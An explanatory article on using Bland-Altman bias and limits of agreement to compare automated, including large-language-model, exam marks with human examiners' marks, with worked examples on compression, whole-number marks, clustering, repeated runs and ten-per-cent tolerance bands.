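# Bland-Altman limits of agreement for comparing automated and human marks

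## How bias and limits of agreement are calculated from two sets of marks

Bland-Altman analysis is a statistical method for measuring how closely two ways of measuring the same thing agree. The medical statisticians Martin Bland and Douglas Altman devised it for clinical instruments. For example, a hospital might use it to decide whether a cheaper or quicker way of measuring lung function can replace its established one. The method takes the difference between the two readings on each patient and summarises those differences by their average and by a range, the limits of agreement, that should hold about 95% of them. The same arithmetic works for measurements outside medicine. Gerke (2020), in *Reporting Standards for a Bland–Altman Agreement Analysis*, describes the limits as a widespread way to compare two methods, instruments or raters, which include examiners.

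A human examiner and an automated marker score the same scripts. The automated marker can be any software that assigns marks, such as a scoring model trained on essays that people have already marked, or a large language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots) working from a mark scheme. An exam board or university department has to decide whether the two can be used interchangeably, so that a candidate's mark can be recorded without noting which of them awarded it.

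The human mark is the established measurement in this comparison, but it may not be the true value. Bland and Altman (1986), in *Statistical methods for assessing agreement between two methods of clinical measurement*, distinguished comparing two methods of measurement from calibration, in which a laboratory measures a known quantity to find the instrument's error. The merit of an essay has no known value, so a difference between the two marks shows that the markers disagree but not which of them is wrong.

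### Why correlation does not answer the question

Two markers agree perfectly only when every automated mark equals the human mark, so that on a plot of one against the other all the points lie on the line of equality. People often start with such a plot and compute the correlation coefficient, r, which runs from −1 to 1. Bland and Altman objected that r equals 1 when the points lie on any rising straight line. For example, an automated marker that gave every script exactly three marks fewer than the human examiner did would still have a correlation of 1 with the examiner.

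In *Applying the Right Statistics*, Bland and Altman (2003) used simulated data to show that correlation does not detect a constant bias. They generated 100 true values and added independent random error twice to produce two measurements, X and Y, with no bias between them and a correlation of 0.86. They then added 2 to every X to create a third measurement, Z. This gave Z a bias of 2 units relative to Y, but its correlation with Y was still 0.86.

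A change of scale doesn't affect r either. An example in the 1986 paper plots skinfold caliper readings against half their values. The correlation is 1, although the two sets of numbers aren't interchangeable. Similarly, software that always awarded half the human mark, giving 4 where the human gave 8 and 8 where the human gave 16, would correlate perfectly with the human marks.

The value of r also depends on the candidates' range of ability, and a wider range raises it. When Bland and Altman split their simulated subjects into those with low and high true values, the correlation between X and Y was 0.60 in the lower group and 0.62 in the upper, compared with 0.86 for all subjects together. The measurement error was the same in each case. A trial of automated marking that sensibly includes very weak and very strong scripts will therefore produce a higher correlation than the same software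 would on a class of students with similar abilities.

The extreme case first drew Bland to the problem. Bland and Altman (2012), in *Agreed Statistics*, recall that around 1978 a cardiologist brought Bland a paper and said that something was wrong with it. The researchers had measured the volume of blood the heart pumps per beat in 20 patients, using each of two methods several times on every patient. The repeated pairs of measurements showed a statistically significant correlation in only one patient, and the researchers concluded that the methods disagreed. Bland saw that if a patient's true value stayed constant, only the measurement errors could correlate. Chance would produce one significant result in 20, however well or badly the methods agreed.

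A small p-value for the correlation coefficient does not show that two sets of marks agree. It is only evidence that they have some linear relation, and Bland and Altman wrote that it would be "amazing" if two methods designed to measure the same quantity were unrelated. Even a very high r does not establish agreement. *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026), a trial of Anthropic's coding agent on handwritten university exams, reports a correlation of 0.97 between human and AI totals, but the AI gave on average 0.68 marks more on a 20-mark exam, with limits of agreement from −0.66 to 2.01.

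Comparing the two average marks also fails, because it misses any disagreement that cancels out. If software gave half the candidates five marks too many and the other half five too few, its average would match the human average exactly. Checking whether a regression line has a slope of 1 is unreliable too, because random error in the marks on the horizontal axis flattens the line. In the simulated data, where neither measurement had any bias, the line for predicting Y from X had a slope of 0.84 (95% confidence interval 0.74 to 0.94). Ordinary marking error would therefore produce a slope below 1 when automated marks are regressed on human marks, even if neither set were biased.

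### From differences to limits

Altman and Bland presented their alternative to correlation at a conference of statisticians in Cambridge in 1981 and published it in *The Statistician* in 1983. Measurement researchers kept using correlation, so they wrote a version for doctors, with a worked example, which *The Lancet* published in 1986. In *Assessing agreement between methods of measurement*, Altman and Bland later wrote that the question had always been how closely two methods agree, not whether they agree, and that the differences between paired measurements answer it much more informatively than a correlation does.

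The first step is to subtract the human mark from the automated mark for each script, giving a difference d. A positive d means that the automated mark was higher. Subtracting in the opposite order works equally well but reverses every sign, so a reader comparing studies has to check which order each one used.

The bias is the mean of the differences over all n scripts:

bias = (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ) / n

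The spread is their standard deviation:

spread = √[ ((d₁ − bias)² + (d₂ − bias)² + … + (dₙ − bias)²) / (n − 1) ]

A machine that took exactly three marks off every script would have a bias of −3 and a spread of zero. One that was right on average but erratic would have a bias near zero and a large spread. The limits of agreement combine the two quantities:

lower limit = bias − 1.96 × spread

upper limit = bias + 1.96 × spread

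The figure 1.96 comes from the normal distribution (the bell-shaped curve), in which 95% of values lie within 1.96 standard deviations of the mean. Bland and Altman sometimes rounded it to 2, an inconsistency they acknowledged in their 2012 account.

All these results are in marks, which makes them easier to use than an index between 0 and 1. *Automated grading of Linux/bash examinations using large language models* (2026) includes error and bias measures because they express disagreement in the original grade units. That study had three evaluators and compared each pair separately, since a difference is calculated from two marks.

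The limits of agreement apply to future marks as well as those already collected. *Agreement Between Methods of Measurement with Multiple Observations Per Individual* (Bland and Altman, 2007) defines them as limits that should contain the difference for 95% of pairs of future measurements on similar individuals. Because the individuals must be similar, limits from a trial on sixteen-year-olds' history essays do not show how the same software will mark undergraduate physics.

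The simple formulas also assume that the pairs of marks are independent, which in practice means one pair per candidate. If a trial takes ten answers from each of twenty candidates and treats them as 200 separate cases, the limits may be too narrow. Bland and Altman cite a comparison of two ways of measuring the heart's output that used 2,390 observations from just seven patients. They also warn against averaging repeated measurements. If software marks each script five times and the trial uses the average, the limits apply to averages of five runs and are too narrow for an exam in which the software will mark each script once.

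The method also assumes that the differences have about the same mean and standard deviation for weak scripts as for strong ones, and that they roughly follow a normal distribution. The marks themselves do not have to be normally distributed. Subtracting one mark from the other removes much of the variation between candidates and leaves mostly marking error, which is more likely to be normal. A histogram of the differences is enough to check the shape of their distribution.

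Bland and Altman proposed a plot to check the other assumption. Each script is a point, with the difference between its two marks on the vertical axis and their mean, the best available estimate of the script's true mark, on the horizontal axis. Three horizontal lines show the bias and the two limits of agreement. If the points form a horizontal band of even width, one bias and one spread describe the whole mark range. If the points slope or fan out, the bias or the spread changes with the mark.

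For decades, people have argued with Bland and Altman about the horizontal axis, usually because they would prefer to put the established method there, which in marking is the human mark, instead of the average of the two methods. But when the human happens to mark a script generously, the human mark goes up and the difference, automated minus human, goes down. The points will therefore slope downward even if the two markers are equally good and neither is biased. In Bland and Altman's simulated data, the difference Y minus X had a correlation of −0.31 with X and 0.21 with Y, both statistically significant but spurious. Its correlation with the average of X and Y was −0.06. In the same paper, they complain that many researchers treat the plot as the analysis, when it is a check on the assumptions behind the limits.

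### The peak-flow example

The worked example in *The Lancet* compared the standard Wright meter with a smaller "mini" version. Both measure peak expiratory flow, the fastest rate at which a person can blow air out, in litres per minute. Bland took two readings with each meter, in random order, from 17 colleagues and relatives he chose to cover a wide range of lung function. The comparison used the first reading from each meter.

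The correlation was 0.94, and the points on a scatter diagram lay fairly close to the line of equality. The mean difference, large meter minus mini meter, was a negligible −2.1 l/min, and the standard deviation of the differences was 38.8 l/min. Using 2 in place of 1.96, Bland and Altman calculated limits of −79.7 and 75.5 l/min. For the same person, the mini meter could therefore read about 80 l/min above the large meter or 76 l/min below it. One subject recorded 178 l/min on the large meter and 259 l/min on the mini meter. Bland and Altman judged this much disagreement unacceptable for clinical purposes and noted that it was not at all obvious from the scatter diagram.

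They based their judgement on how doctors use the readings. If the two meters were unlikely to differ by more than about 10 l/min, they reasoned, the mini meter could replace the large one because no decision about a patient would change, but it probably could not if the difference could reach 100 l/min. They called the choice of a limit between those figures "a question of judgment". Ideally, the investigator chooses the limit in advance to help interpret the results and decide the sample size.

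In a second example in the paper, two methods of measuring oxygen saturation in the blood differed by 0.42 percentage points on average. The confidence interval, 0.13 to 0.70, excluded zero, so the bias was statistically significant. The limits of agreement were −2.0 and 2.8. Bland and Altman still accepted the new method, because differences of that size would not matter clinically. The peak-flow meters, by contrast, were not interchangeable even though they had hardly any bias.

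### Ten scripts marked out of 20

The marks below are invented to show the arithmetic. A human examiner and an automated marker each scored the same ten exam scripts out of 20.

| Script | Human mark | Automated mark | Difference | Mean of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 11 | −1 | 11.5 |
| 2 | 15 | 14 | −1 | 14.5 |
| 3 | 9 | 10 | +1 | 9.5 |
| 4 | 17 | 15 | −2 | 16 |
| 5 | 11 | 11 | 0 | 11 |
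| 6 | 14 | 12 | −2 | 13 |
| 7 | 8 | 9 | +1 | 8.5 |
| 8 | 16 | 14 | −2 | 15 |
| 9 | 13 | 12 | −1 | 12.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The differences add up to −7, so the bias is −0.7. Automated marking therefore lowers the group's average mark from 12.5 to 11.8. A consistent bias is the easier fault to correct. Bland and Altman note that one can subtract it from the new method, which here means adding 0.7 to every automated mark.

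Subtracting the bias from each difference, squaring the results and adding them gives 12.1. Dividing by 9 gives 1.34, and the square root of that is the spread, 1.16 marks. The spread measures how much the disagreement varies from script to script, so adding the same amount to every mark does not change it.

Multiplying 1.16 by 1.96 gives 2.27, so the limits of agreement are −0.7 − 2.27 = −2.97 and −0.7 + 2.27 = 1.57. An examiner can expect the machine's mark to fall between about three marks below the human mark and about one and a half above it on roughly 95% of similar scripts. Correcting the bias would centre the limits on zero, at −2.27 and 2.27, without bringing them closer together.

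The correlation (r) is 0.98, but it is of little use to an examiner. Subtracting another three marks from every automated mark would change the bias to −3.7 and leave r at 0.98. With the original marks, r falls to 0.94 when it is calculated from only the five scripts with the lowest human marks, or only the five with the highest.

Suppose the department had decided beforehand to accept differences of up to 2 marks either way. Judged on the ten observed differences alone, the machine would pass, since no script is more than 2 marks out. But the lower limit, at −2.97, is nearly a mark outside the accepted range. The observed differences come from scripts the department has already seen, whereas the limits estimate the range for scripts it has not. Even if the limits were exactly right, a sample of ten would on average contain only half a script beyond them, so finding no bad case among ten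 is weak reassurance.

Marks are whole numbers, so no script can differ by 2.97 marks, and a normal curve only approximates the differences. If we fit a normal curve with this bias and spread and round to whole marks, about 6 in 100 scripts get an automated mark at least three below the human mark, or about 60 candidates in an exam of 1,000. This estimate is rough because ten scripts give wide confidence intervals around both limits. It also uses a single bias of −0.7, although the differences on the plot fall from +1 on the weakest work to −2 on the strongest.

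### Limits are estimated, a tolerance band is chosen

The department chose the 2-mark tolerance in that example. A tolerance band is the range of differences that someone has decided to accept, so it could not have been calculated from the ten differences. The limits of agreement are calculated from the marks, and two people who use the same marks and formula will get the same limits whatever they think of automated marking.

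About 95% of differences fall within the limits of agreement for any marker whose differences are roughly normal, however bad the marker is. Reporting this percentage can sound like a pass because people usually take a limit to mean the most that is acceptable. For example, software with no bias and a standard deviation of differences of 5 marks would have limits of −9.8 and 9.8 on a 20-mark exam, and about 95% of its differences would fall between them.

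In *Interpreting the limits of agreement*, written in 2009 for researchers who kept asking what counts as good agreement, Bland uses a blood pressure example to separate estimating the limits from deciding how close they need to be. A clinician might say that two methods are interchangeable if their readings are within 10 mm Hg of each other. The statistician estimates the limits of agreement and checks whether they are closer than that. Bland insists that whoever needs the measurements must choose the 10 mm Hg, with no say from the statistician.

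The corresponding test for marks is whether both limits lie inside the tolerance band. With limits of −2.97 and 1.57, the invented machine fails against a band of 2 marks either way and narrowly passes against a band of 3. Both verdicts are correct, and a department can use different bands for different purposes. Bland and Altman expected the acceptable disagreement to vary in this way, and a teacher might tolerate a 3-mark gap on weekly homework but not in a final exam. The department should set the band before calculating the limits, because anyone who has already seen −2.97 and would like to use the software has a reason to decide that 3 marks is acceptable.

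## When a single bias and a single spread describe marks badly

In the ten-script example, the machine gave the weakest scripts higher marks than the examiner did and the strongest scripts lower marks, and the bias of −0.7 averages these opposite errors. The limits of agreement assume a constant bias and spread, roughly normal differences, and independent pairs, and exam marks can violate every one of these assumptions.

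### Compression tilts the plot

A marker compresses when it uses a narrower range of marks than another marker, raising weak work and lowering strong work. On a Bland-Altman plot, compression appears as a downward slope. To see why, write A for the automated mark and H for the human mark on the same script, so that the difference is D = A − H and the mean of the two is M = (A + H)/2. The covariance of D and M, which is negative when one tends to fall as the other rises, is:

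cov(D, M) = ½ cov(A − H, A + H)

= ½ [var(A) + cov(A, H) − cov(H, A) − var(H)]

= ½ [var(A) − var(H)]

The two middle terms cancel. Dividing by the variance of M gives the slope of the least-squares line through the plot:

slope = [var(A) − var(H)] / [2 var(M)]

The direction of the slope therefore depends only on which marker's marks vary more. In the ten-script example the automated marks have a variance of 3.96 and the human marks 9.17, so the covariance is −2.61. The variance of M is 6.23, which makes the slope −0.42. The line predicts a difference of +0.8 where the two marks average 8.5, zero at about 10.5, and −2.3 at 16.

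Adding 0.7 to every automated mark would remove the bias but leave this slope unchanged. The two weakest scripts would then be marked 1.7 too high instead of 1, and the strongest would still be marked 1.3 too low. The class average would match the examiner's, but the gap between the best and worst scripts would still be 6 marks, compared with 9 in the examiner's marking.

A downward slope can occur without compression, because random error also adds to the variance of the marks. Suppose the true merit of the scripts has a standard deviation of 3 marks, and both markers are right on average at every level. If the machine's random error has a standard deviation of 1 mark and the examiner's has 2, their marks have variances of 10 and 13, and the slope is −0.15. Bland and Altman (1995), in *Comparing methods of measurement*, acknowledged this possibility, but expected real variation between subjects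 to outweigh this effect unless one method had considerably more error than the other.

Arithmetic can sometimes rule this explanation out. If independent random errors were the only cause of disagreement, the gap between the two variances would equal the difference between the error variances, and the variance of D would equal their sum, so the gap could never exceed the variance of D. In the ten-script example, the gap is 5.21 and the variance of D is 1.34, so unequal error can't explain the slope, at least if these ten scripts are typical.

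Random error can also hide a real trend. Taffé (2018), in *Effective plots to assess bias and precision in method comparison studies*, simulated a new method that read too low for small values and too high for large ones, but had less random error than the reference. The two effects offset each other, so the plot looked flat. When Taffé recalibrated the new method to remove its bias, the plot sloped. A machine that compresses marks but is also erratic could produce a similarly misleading flat plot. Taffé's method separates the effects, but it needs several reference measurements per subject, and the simulation used 10 to 15 on each of 100 people. Few exam boards have that many independent human marks for each script.

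Developers often train scoring models to predict human marks with the smallest squared error. Unless the predictions are perfect, they vary less than the human marks. Hopkins (2004), in *Bias in Bland-Altman but not Regression Validity Analyses*, simulated an instrument calibrated in this way and checked it on 400 new subjects. A regression of the reference values on the instrument's readings had a slope of 1.03, close to the ideal of 1, but the Bland-Altman plot of instrument minus reference had a slope of −0.19. Hopkins concluded that researchers should use regression instead of the plot.

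When examiner marks are regressed on software marks, a slope of 1 and an intercept of zero mean that scripts given 12 by the software average 12 from the examiner. If 18 is near the top of the range, scripts given 18 by the examiner will still average less than 18 from the software. Some of those 18s will have been generous, but a candidate whose work merits 18 also tends to lose marks. A strong candidate can therefore have a complaint even when the developer has calibrated the model correctly.

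### Compression in fifty bioscience essays

In *Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments*, Kay, Rutherford and colleagues (2026) compared ChatGPT's marks with those of university staff on 50 first-year bioscience essays of about 1,500 words. One academic had marked each essay on seven criteria, and a weighted combination of the seven gave an overall mark out of 100. The researchers chose the essays from a pool of 450 to cover a wide range of those marks.

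The study tested ChatGPT-4o and GPT-5.1 Instant under four prompting conditions. In condition A, the model received only the essay and the marking criteria. Condition B used the same material but presented the essays one after another in a single chat. Condition C added examples of human marks, and condition D also added the markers' feedback.

The human marks averaged 66.1. The automated averages ranged from 3.6 marks lower (GPT-5.1, condition A) to 7.3 higher (GPT-5.1, condition B). ChatGPT-4o in condition A came closest, at 1.2 marks higher, which was not a statistically significant difference. But in all four conditions, both models' overall marks were less spread out than the human markers', with an estimated standard deviation 1.5 to 4.5 marks lower. The spread narrowed most in condition B. Providing examples of human marking helped only modestly and inconsistently.

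Agreement on individual essays was much worse than the averages suggest. Across the models and conditions, the difference ranged from −24 to +21 for the overall mark and from −37 to +40 for the organisation criterion. Kay and colleagues estimated that the models would give about 16 marks more than the human mark to an essay with a human mark of 50, and about 13 fewer to one with a human mark of 80. They also point to a Cambridge-led study of psychology essays that found similar compression of marks.

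Both models were out of date when the paper appeared in August 2026, so these differences may not be the same size in current systems. A separate problem is that the estimates at 50 and 80 treat the single human mark as the measure of an essay's quality.

### Which mark belongs on the horizontal axis

Bland and Altman warned against plotting the difference against the established method, here the human mark, because this creates a false downward slope. They calculated that if the two sets of marks have equal variances and a correlation of ρ, the expected correlation between the difference and the human mark is −√[(1 − ρ)/2]. This is −0.29 when ρ is 0.83, and −0.5 when ρ is 0.5. The lower the correlation between the two sets of marks, the more one marker will appear to be compressing the scale, even though the variances are equal.

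Bland and Altman compared 200 pairs of blood pressure readings, one from the finger and one from the arm, the standard method. The difference, finger minus arm, had a correlation of +0.17 with the average of the two readings but −0.14 with the arm reading alone, so the choice of horizontal axis reversed the apparent trend.

Krouwer (2008), in *Why Bland-Altman plots should use X, not (Y+X)/2*, argues for plotting differences against X rather than the mean of the two methods when X is a reference method. The documentation for the statistics package MedCalc, *Bland-Altman plot*, lists both options and cites Krouwer for plotting against a reference or "gold standard".

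Whether to plot the differences against the human mark or against the mean of the two marks depends on how exact the human mark is. Suppose again that both markers are right on average and that their random errors are independent. The covariance of the difference with the human mark is then minus the human error variance, and its covariance with the mean is half the machine's error variance minus half the human's. If the human mark had no error, only the second covariance would be nonzero, so the mean would be the misleading axis. More generally, the human mark is the safer axis only when its error variance is less than a third of the machine's.

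Exam boards often check markers against a definitive mark set by a senior examiner, but seniority alone does not make that mark exact enough to serve as the reference. If the machine's random error is about as large as one examiner's, the reference would have to average more than three independent human marks for its error variance to fall below a third of the machine's. Without such a reference, the mean of the two marks is the better default.

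Kay and colleagues found that the automated mark rose on average by only 0.038 for each additional human mark, whereas perfect agreement would give 1. Some of that shortfall is an artefact of how the essays were chosen, since each had one human marker and the researchers selected essays by that person's marks. An essay chosen for its unusually high mark is more likely than most to have had a generous marker, and a second human would probably have marked it lower too.

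The artefact can't account for nearly all of the flattening, though. If the models tracked quality one for one, error in the human marks could reduce the slope to 0.038 only if it made up about 96% of their variance. Compression is not enough to explain the slope either. The slope equals the correlation between the two sets of marks multiplied by the ratio of their standard deviations. Even at the strongest compression in the study, where the models' marks had 28% of the human variability on a criterion, a machine whose marks correlated perfectly with the examiner's would have a slope of about 0.28. This comparison is rough because the single slope covers all the criteria, but it suggests that the models also disagreed with the examiners about which essays were better.

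### Limits that change with the mark

In 1986 Bland and Altman recommended taking logarithms when the differences grow in proportion to the size of the measurement. Their example compared two ultrasound measurements of how fast the heart muscle shortens, which disagreed more at higher speeds. After the transformation, the limits of agreement became ratios, and one measurement would be between 0.80 and 1.27 times the other in about 95% of cases. Bland and Altman recommended no other transformation for this purpose, because only logarithms give results that are easy to interpret when converted back.

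Logarithms suit exam marks badly. A mark of zero has no logarithm, and the gap between 1 and 2 marks becomes much larger than the gap between 18 and 19. Disagreement on a bounded scale also has to shrink near the top. If two marks out of 20 average 19, they can differ by at most 2 marks, as 18 and 20 do. On a scale from 0 to K, the largest possible difference between two marks with mean M is twice the smaller of M and K − M, which confines the points on the plot to a diamond. Logarithms also don't remove compression. In the ten-script example, the ratio of the automated to the human mark still falls from 1.13 on the weakest script to 0.88 on the strongest.

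In 1999 Bland and Altman published a more flexible method, which Chatfield, Cole and colleagues (2024), in *blandaltman*, built into a command for the statistics program Stata. It replaces the horizontal lines with limits that vary along the plot:

1. Fit a line predicting D from M. Its height at each M is the bias there.
2. Take the vertical distance of each point from that line, ignoring its sign, and fit a second line predicting this distance from M.
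3. Multiply the second line by √(π/2), or about 1.25, to turn an average distance into a standard deviation, assuming normal errors.
4. Draw the limits 1.96 of these standard deviations above and below the first line.

If the second line is flat, one standard deviation around the sloping line is enough. For the ten scripts it is 0.53, so the limits lie 1.05 marks either side of the sloping line. The limits run from −0.2 to 1.9 where the two marks average 8.5, and from −3.4 to −1.3 where they average 16, so the machine will almost always give strong work a lower mark than the examiner does.

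The original limits, −2.97 and 1.57, fell just inside a tolerance band of 3 marks either way, but the lower limit of −3.4 for the strongest scripts falls outside it. Bland and Altman wrote that ignoring a complicated relationship between difference and mean tends to make the limits too wide, and so should not lead anyone to accept a poor method. The single pair of limits is wider here, at 4.5 marks from top to bottom compared with 2.1, but it does not extend low enough for the strongest scripts. A department that relied on it could accept a machine whose marks for those scripts differ from human marks by more than the tolerance.

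Regression-based limits suit bounded marks better than logarithms do. However, a straight line for the spread can't fit disagreement that is greatest in the middle of the scale and shrinks towards both ends. Taffé allows a curve instead. With a few hundred scripts, a department could also group them by the mean of the two marks and calculate the bias and spread separately for low, middle and high marks. Ten scripts are far too few for either approach, and the figures above only illustrate the method.

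Once the machine marks alone, the mean of the two marks is unknown. A department that wants to correct for compression can instead predict the human mark from the automated one. Bland and Altman endorsed this use of regression in 2003, with a 95% prediction interval in place of the limits of agreement. In their simulated data, the interval extended an average of 2.85 units either side of the prediction, almost the same as the limits of agreement of −2.92 and 2.80. For the ten scripts, the predicted human mark is 8.3 for an automated mark of 9 and 17.3 for an automated mark of 15. Stretching the marks also increases their random errors by about half, so the department would need to test the corrected marks on new scripts.

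### Whole-number marks and the ends of the scale

Whole-number marks can make the limits of agreement meaningless on a short question, though they do little harm to the normal approximation on a long paper. Suppose an automated marker matches the examiner on 80% of answers to a 5-mark question, is one mark higher on 10% and is one mark lower on 10%. The standard deviation of the differences is 0.45, so the limits are −0.88 and 0.88. A fifth of the differences fall outside these limits, which should contain 95%. If the marker gets worse and matches on only 70%, with the other 30% split evenly between one mark higher and one mark lower, the limits widen to −1.07 and 1.07 and contain every difference.

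For such questions, a table showing the percentage of marks that are identical, one mark apart and two marks apart is more informative than the limits. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the observed differences are another option. They do not require a normal distribution, but they jump from one whole mark to the next and need a large sample. A coarse marking scheme can produce similar jumps on a long scale. Staff in the bioscience study could award only marks ending in 2, 5 or 8, so the smallest possible disagreement on a criterion was 3 marks out of 100.

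The ends of the scale also skew the differences. The machine can only match or go below an examiner's mark of 20 out of 20, and can only match or go above a mark of 0. Even a machine that does not compress marks will therefore appear harsh on scripts with full human marks and lenient on scripts with none. If many candidates score near the maximum, a histogram of the differences will have a long tail on one side, and limits placed at equal distances from the bias will be too wide on the other.

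### Several answers from one student

An automated marker may mark a student down for something that runs through the whole paper, such as a terse style or untidy handwriting. The differences on that student's answers will then tend to have the same sign. For medical data with this structure, Bland and Altman (2007) split the variance of the differences into within-subject and between-subject parts, then added them to get the variance of the difference for a single new pair of measurements.

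Bland and Altman applied the method to 60 pairs of heart measurements from 12 patients. The variance was 0.17 within patients and 0.81 between them, giving a standard deviation of 0.99. Treating all 60 pairs as if they came from different patients gave 0.96, and both calculations gave limits of −1.3 and 2.5 to one decimal place. Ignoring the clustering made little difference because each patient supplied only a few pairs, but the error grows as the number of pairs per patient rises. The 2007 paper also corrects a mistake in the 1999 instructions, which multiplied by a factor when calculating the variance between subjects instead of dividing by it.

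Clustering by student matters more when the answers in an exam are added into a total. Suppose the differences on single answers have a variance of 1, of which 0.25 lies between students and 0.75 within them. On a ten-question paper, the between-student part adds up instead of cancelling, so the difference in total marks has a variance of 10² × 0.25 + 10 × 0.75 = 32.5. Its standard deviation is 5.7 marks, compared with 3.2 if the differences were independent. A university that records only the total can avoid the problem by calculating one difference per student from the two totals.

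### Repeated automated runs

A large language model can give the same script different marks on different runs. Kay and colleagues had each model mark 15 of the essays five times, in a new chat each time. The median standard deviation of an essay's overall mark was 1.5 marks for ChatGPT-4o and 2.0 for GPT-5.1. On single criteria it reached 5.0 and 5.4, respectively.

If a trial averages several runs but the live exam will use only one, the department has to put back the variation that averaging removed. For two measurements by each method, Bland and Altman gave the corrected standard deviation in 1986 as:

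corrected spread = √(s_D² + ¼s₁² + ¼s₂²)

Here s_D is the standard deviation of the differences between the two methods' averages, and s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the differences between each method's first and second measurements. For the peak-flow meters these were 33.2, 21.6 and 28.2 l/min, which gives a corrected standard deviation of 37.7 l/min. The single readings gave 38.8 l/min, so the correction recovered nearly all of the spread that averaging had removed.

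A marking trial will more often have several automated marks and one human mark per script. The human term is then zero because the human marks are not averaged. For m automated runs, the method in the 2007 paper amounts to taking the variance of the differences based on averaged marks and adding (1 − 1/m) times the variance between runs on the same script. Suppose five-run averages give a spread of 1.5 marks and runs on the same script have a standard deviation of 1 mark. The single-run spread is then √(1.5² + 0.8 × 1²) = 1.75 marks, and the limits widen from 2.9 to 3.4 marks either side of the bias.

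The correction requires independent repeat marks. Each run must start afresh, without access to the earlier mark, and an examiner who remembers a script cannot mark it independently a second time. The correction accounts only for variation between runs. If a model gives an essay about 15 marks too few every time, repeating the run will not reveal the error and averaging the runs will not reduce it.

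## The case for a fixed band of ten per cent of the mark scale

A department has to choose its tolerance band before it sees any differences, and the simplest choice is a fixed share of the marks available. Ten per cent is 2 marks on a 20-mark exam and 10 marks on a 100-mark exam. The department in the ten-script example used this rule to choose its band of 2 marks out of 20, which its machine failed to meet.

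Teachers, candidates and software suppliers can understand "within 2 marks out of 20" without knowing any statistics. The department can publish the band before the trial. The rule needs no second human marker and no grade boundaries, so a small department can apply it as easily as an exam board can. Examining bodies already check human markers against bands of this kind, so the department would only be extending that check to automated marking.

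All of these advantages would apply equally to a band of five per cent or fifteen. The choice of ten needs its own justification.

### Where the figure comes from

Jade and Yartsev (2025), in *ChatGPT for Automated Grading of Short Answer Questions in Mechanical Ventilation*, compared ChatGPT's marks with a human expert's on a postgraduate medical course. They described 10% either way, or 1 mark out of 10, as the "usual acceptable range" of disagreement between graders in a high-stakes exam. The two marks differed by more than this for 63% of the answers.

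Jade and Yartsev cited two works for the range. *Educational Testing and Validity of Conclusions in the Scholarship of Teaching* (Peeters, Beltyukova and Martin, 2013) is an article for researchers in pharmacy education. Its abstract covers reliability, agreement between raters, measurement error and effect size, and calls for better reporting of all of these, but gives no numerical band. *Assessing Performance* (Johnson, Penny and Gordon, 2008) is a 355-page handbook on designing and scoring performance tasks, which Jade and Yartsev cited without a page number. They did not identify a passage in either work that states a ten per cent rule.

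Jade and Yartsev also cite Peeters and colleagues for the consistency that high-stakes marking requires, which is closer to the subject of that article. But a standard for reliability does not translate into a fixed band in marks. Bramley (2007), in *Quantifying marker agreement*, a guide written for the exam organisation Cambridge Assessment, explains that reliability is a ratio: the variance of candidates' true marks divided by the variance of the marks they received. To turn it into marks, one needs to know how widely the candidates' marks vary:

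standard error of measurement = SD of candidates' marks × √(1 − reliability)

About 95% of the marks a candidate might receive lie within two standard errors of the true mark. Suppose a board requires a reliability of 0.9 on a 100-mark exam. Two standard errors are then 6.3 marks if the candidates' marks have a standard deviation of 10, 9.5 marks if it is 15, and 12.6 marks if it is 20. A band of ten per cent is about right when the standard deviation is 15, but the same reliability standard would justify a narrower band when it is 10 and a wider one when it is 20.

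Ten per cent is therefore best treated as a convention. A department can still adopt it, but should justify the choice by what a 10-mark error would do in its own exam rather than by calling it the usual range.

### Within ten per cent of what?

*Grading exams using large language models* (Flodén, 2024), an early study of ChatGPT, reported its results in a similar form. ChatGPT 3.5 marked 463 responses from three Master's-level exams at least three times each, for a total of 1,389 gradings. Its score for the whole exam was within 10% of the teacher's in 70% of gradings, and within 5% in 31%. That model is long out of date, so these figures are not a guide to current software.

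The two percentages imply that 39% of the gradings were off by between 5% and 10%, a larger share than were off by less than 5%. If the differences followed a bell curve centred on zero, the smaller errors would be more common. ChatGPT's scores were only marginally higher than the teachers' on average, so it may have been generous on one exam and harsh on another. It also tended to avoid very high and very low scores on individual questions, the compression described earlier. It gave the same grade as the teacher to only 30% of the exams and an adjacent grade to another 45%, so a quarter were off by at least two grades.

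Seventy per cent is well short of the 95% that limits of agreement describe. To decide whether a machine passes, someone must choose both a band and the share of differences that must fall inside it. Suppose a 20-mark exam has a band of 2 marks either way, and a machine has no bias and normally distributed differences. If 70% of the differences are inside the band, their standard deviation is about 1.9 marks and the limits of agreement are −3.8 and 3.8, nearly twice as wide as the band. For both limits to fit inside the band, the standard deviation could be no more than 1.02 marks.

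"Within 10% of the teachers' gradings" can mean within ten per cent of the mark scale or of the mark the teacher awarded. If a teacher gave a script 40 out of 100, the first reading allows the machine to award anything from 30 to 50, and the second only 36 to 44. The two bands have the same width only when the teacher awards full marks. A band based on the mark awarded narrows as the mark falls, and at zero it allows no difference. The result also depends on whose mark is the base, since a gap between 50 and 45 is 10% of the higher mark and 11% of the lower.

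In the ten-script example, all ten automated marks differ from the examiner's by no more than ten per cent of the scale, but only five differ by no more than ten per cent of the examiner's mark. Two of the other five are only 1 mark out. They fail because the examiner gave those scripts 8 and 9, and 1 mark is more than ten per cent of either.

### Bands in examining practice

*Judge Ratings with Forced Agreement*, a short note on performance assessment, describes a common rule in examining programmes where two judges rate each piece of work independently. If their ratings differ by more than one category, a third judge rates the work, and the new rating replaces whichever original rating was further from it. The programme may retrain or dismiss judges who disagree too often, which puts pressure on them to conform. Under this rule, the recorded pairs of ratings never differ by more than one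 category. A department that used these ratings to estimate how closely people naturally agree would be measuring the effect of the rule.

For essay questions worth 10 marks or more, Bramley proposed reporting the proportion of scripts on which a marker comes within N marks of the principal examiner, the senior person responsible for the paper. N can increase with the maximum mark for the question. In Bramley's illustration, N is 1 for a 15-mark question, or about 7% of the scale, and the marker comes within that range on 78% of answers. For questions worth only 1 to 3 marks with a known correct answer, Bramley recommended reporting exact agreement.

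Bramley did not give a formula for N or say what proportion would be good enough. Bramley also recommended examining the mean and standard deviation of the differences, because a single proportion does not distinguish a consistently severe marker from an erratic one. The band is useful for communicating a result, but someone investigating the marker needs the underlying differences.

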